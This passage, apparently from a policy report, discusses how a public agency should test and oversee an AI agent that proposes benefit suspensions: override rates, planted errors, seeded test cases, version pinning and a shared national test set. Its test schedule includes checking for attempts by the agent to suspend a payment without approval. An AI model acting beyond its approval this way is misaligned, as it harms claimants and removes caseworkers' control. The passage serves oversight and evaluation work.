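The override rate alone can't show whether escalation works. In the earlier staffing example, the agent was wrong in 24% of the cases it escalated, and caseworkers corrected 70% of those errors, so they overrode it in about 17% of escalated cases. If they became careless and corrected only 46%, the override rate would fall to 11%. It would also fall to about 11% if they stayed just as careful and the agent's error rate dropped to 16%. A manager looking only at overrides could easily mistake careless review for a more accurate agent.

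*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the system. A second caseworker could decide 50 approved suspensions a month without seeing the first decision. This uses real cases, so nobody can recognise them as artificial, but the second caseworker may share the first one's blind spots. An agency with enough staff should run these audits as well as tests with artificial cases.

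Managers should not use the results to rank individual caseworkers. With about nine planted errors per person each month, one caseworker could easily catch eight and an equally careful colleague five. Caseworkers who fear a bad score will also reject proposals to be safe, and claimants will wait longer for increases they are due. To detect this, the agency should also plant some correct proposals and count how many the caseworkers reject.

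### Who runs the tests, and when

The supplier can test the agent more often and more cheaply than anyone else, but it gains from a good result. The agency knows its own records and claimants, but a manager who has promised savings may also want the agent to pass. An outside auditor has less at stake but may know less about how the agency works. Each should therefore run or check part of the testing.

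| Test | Who runs it | Who sees the results | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General failures and error rates at each threshold | System developer | Every agency that uses the agent | Before each new version |
| Attempts to suspend a test payment without approval | An agency official | The official responsible for the protocol | Monthly, and after every update |
| Full set of seeded cases | Agency staff outside the casework team, with some cases that an auditor chose | Senior managers, the auditor and, in summary, the public | Before launch, every year, and after any change listed below |
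| Planted errors in the queue | The same staff | Caseworkers and managers, as team totals | Monthly, with an extra round after a change to the approval screen |

The agency should repeat the full test whenever the underlying model changes, because a newer model may be better at acting and worse at holding back. It should do the same after any change to the agent's instructions, its tools, the records it consults or how it scores its confidence. Yorke's results suggest that changes to the instructions or output format, which a supplier might call minor, can alter both the answers and the number of cases flagged. If an urgent security fix cannot wait for the full test, the agency could run 60 of the cases the same day and require a caseworker to approve every change to a payment until it has finished the rest.

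This depends on the agency knowing that something has changed. Yorke accessed her model through a general name, which its developer can point at a newer version, so she could not tell whether some differences came from her settings or from the passage of time. An agency should have its supplier use a dated version of the model where available. The rules do not always help, since the UK's template for recording public-sector AI lets a body leave the model's specification blank for some off-the-shelf products.

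Many public bodies will struggle to do all this alone. In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work on or with AI in UK public services, many of them in local government. The interviewees described staff without the necessary skills, a lack of standard measures, and few suppliers to choose from. One said councils were "at the mercy of vendors to an extent" when asking for changes.

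A national body could write and update a shared set of seeded cases, keep them secret from suppliers, and run them for any council that asks. Each council would add about 50 of its own, covering local records and the languages its residents speak. The national body could also compare results and warn the other councils when one council's test revealed a failure. The local cases would also help because, if every council used the same agent and the same test, a gap in the test would affect all of them.

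The agency could meet part of Green's demand for public review by publishing a summary of its test results. The summary should give the number of cases, how many each trigger missed, the longest waits and the share of planted errors that caseworkers caught, but not the cases themselves. Claimants' advocates could then ask why the agency tested only 12 reports in Arabic, or why it still uses an agent whose reviewers catch fewer than half its mistakes.

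The agency should decide what counts as a failure, and what will follow from one, before it sees any results. It could decide, for example, that after a missed suspension the agent may not propose suspensions until the supplier has fixed the fault, and that the agency will also withhold any payment the contract allows. The agency should then test the repair on new cases, because the supplier may have fixed only the cases it saw fail.
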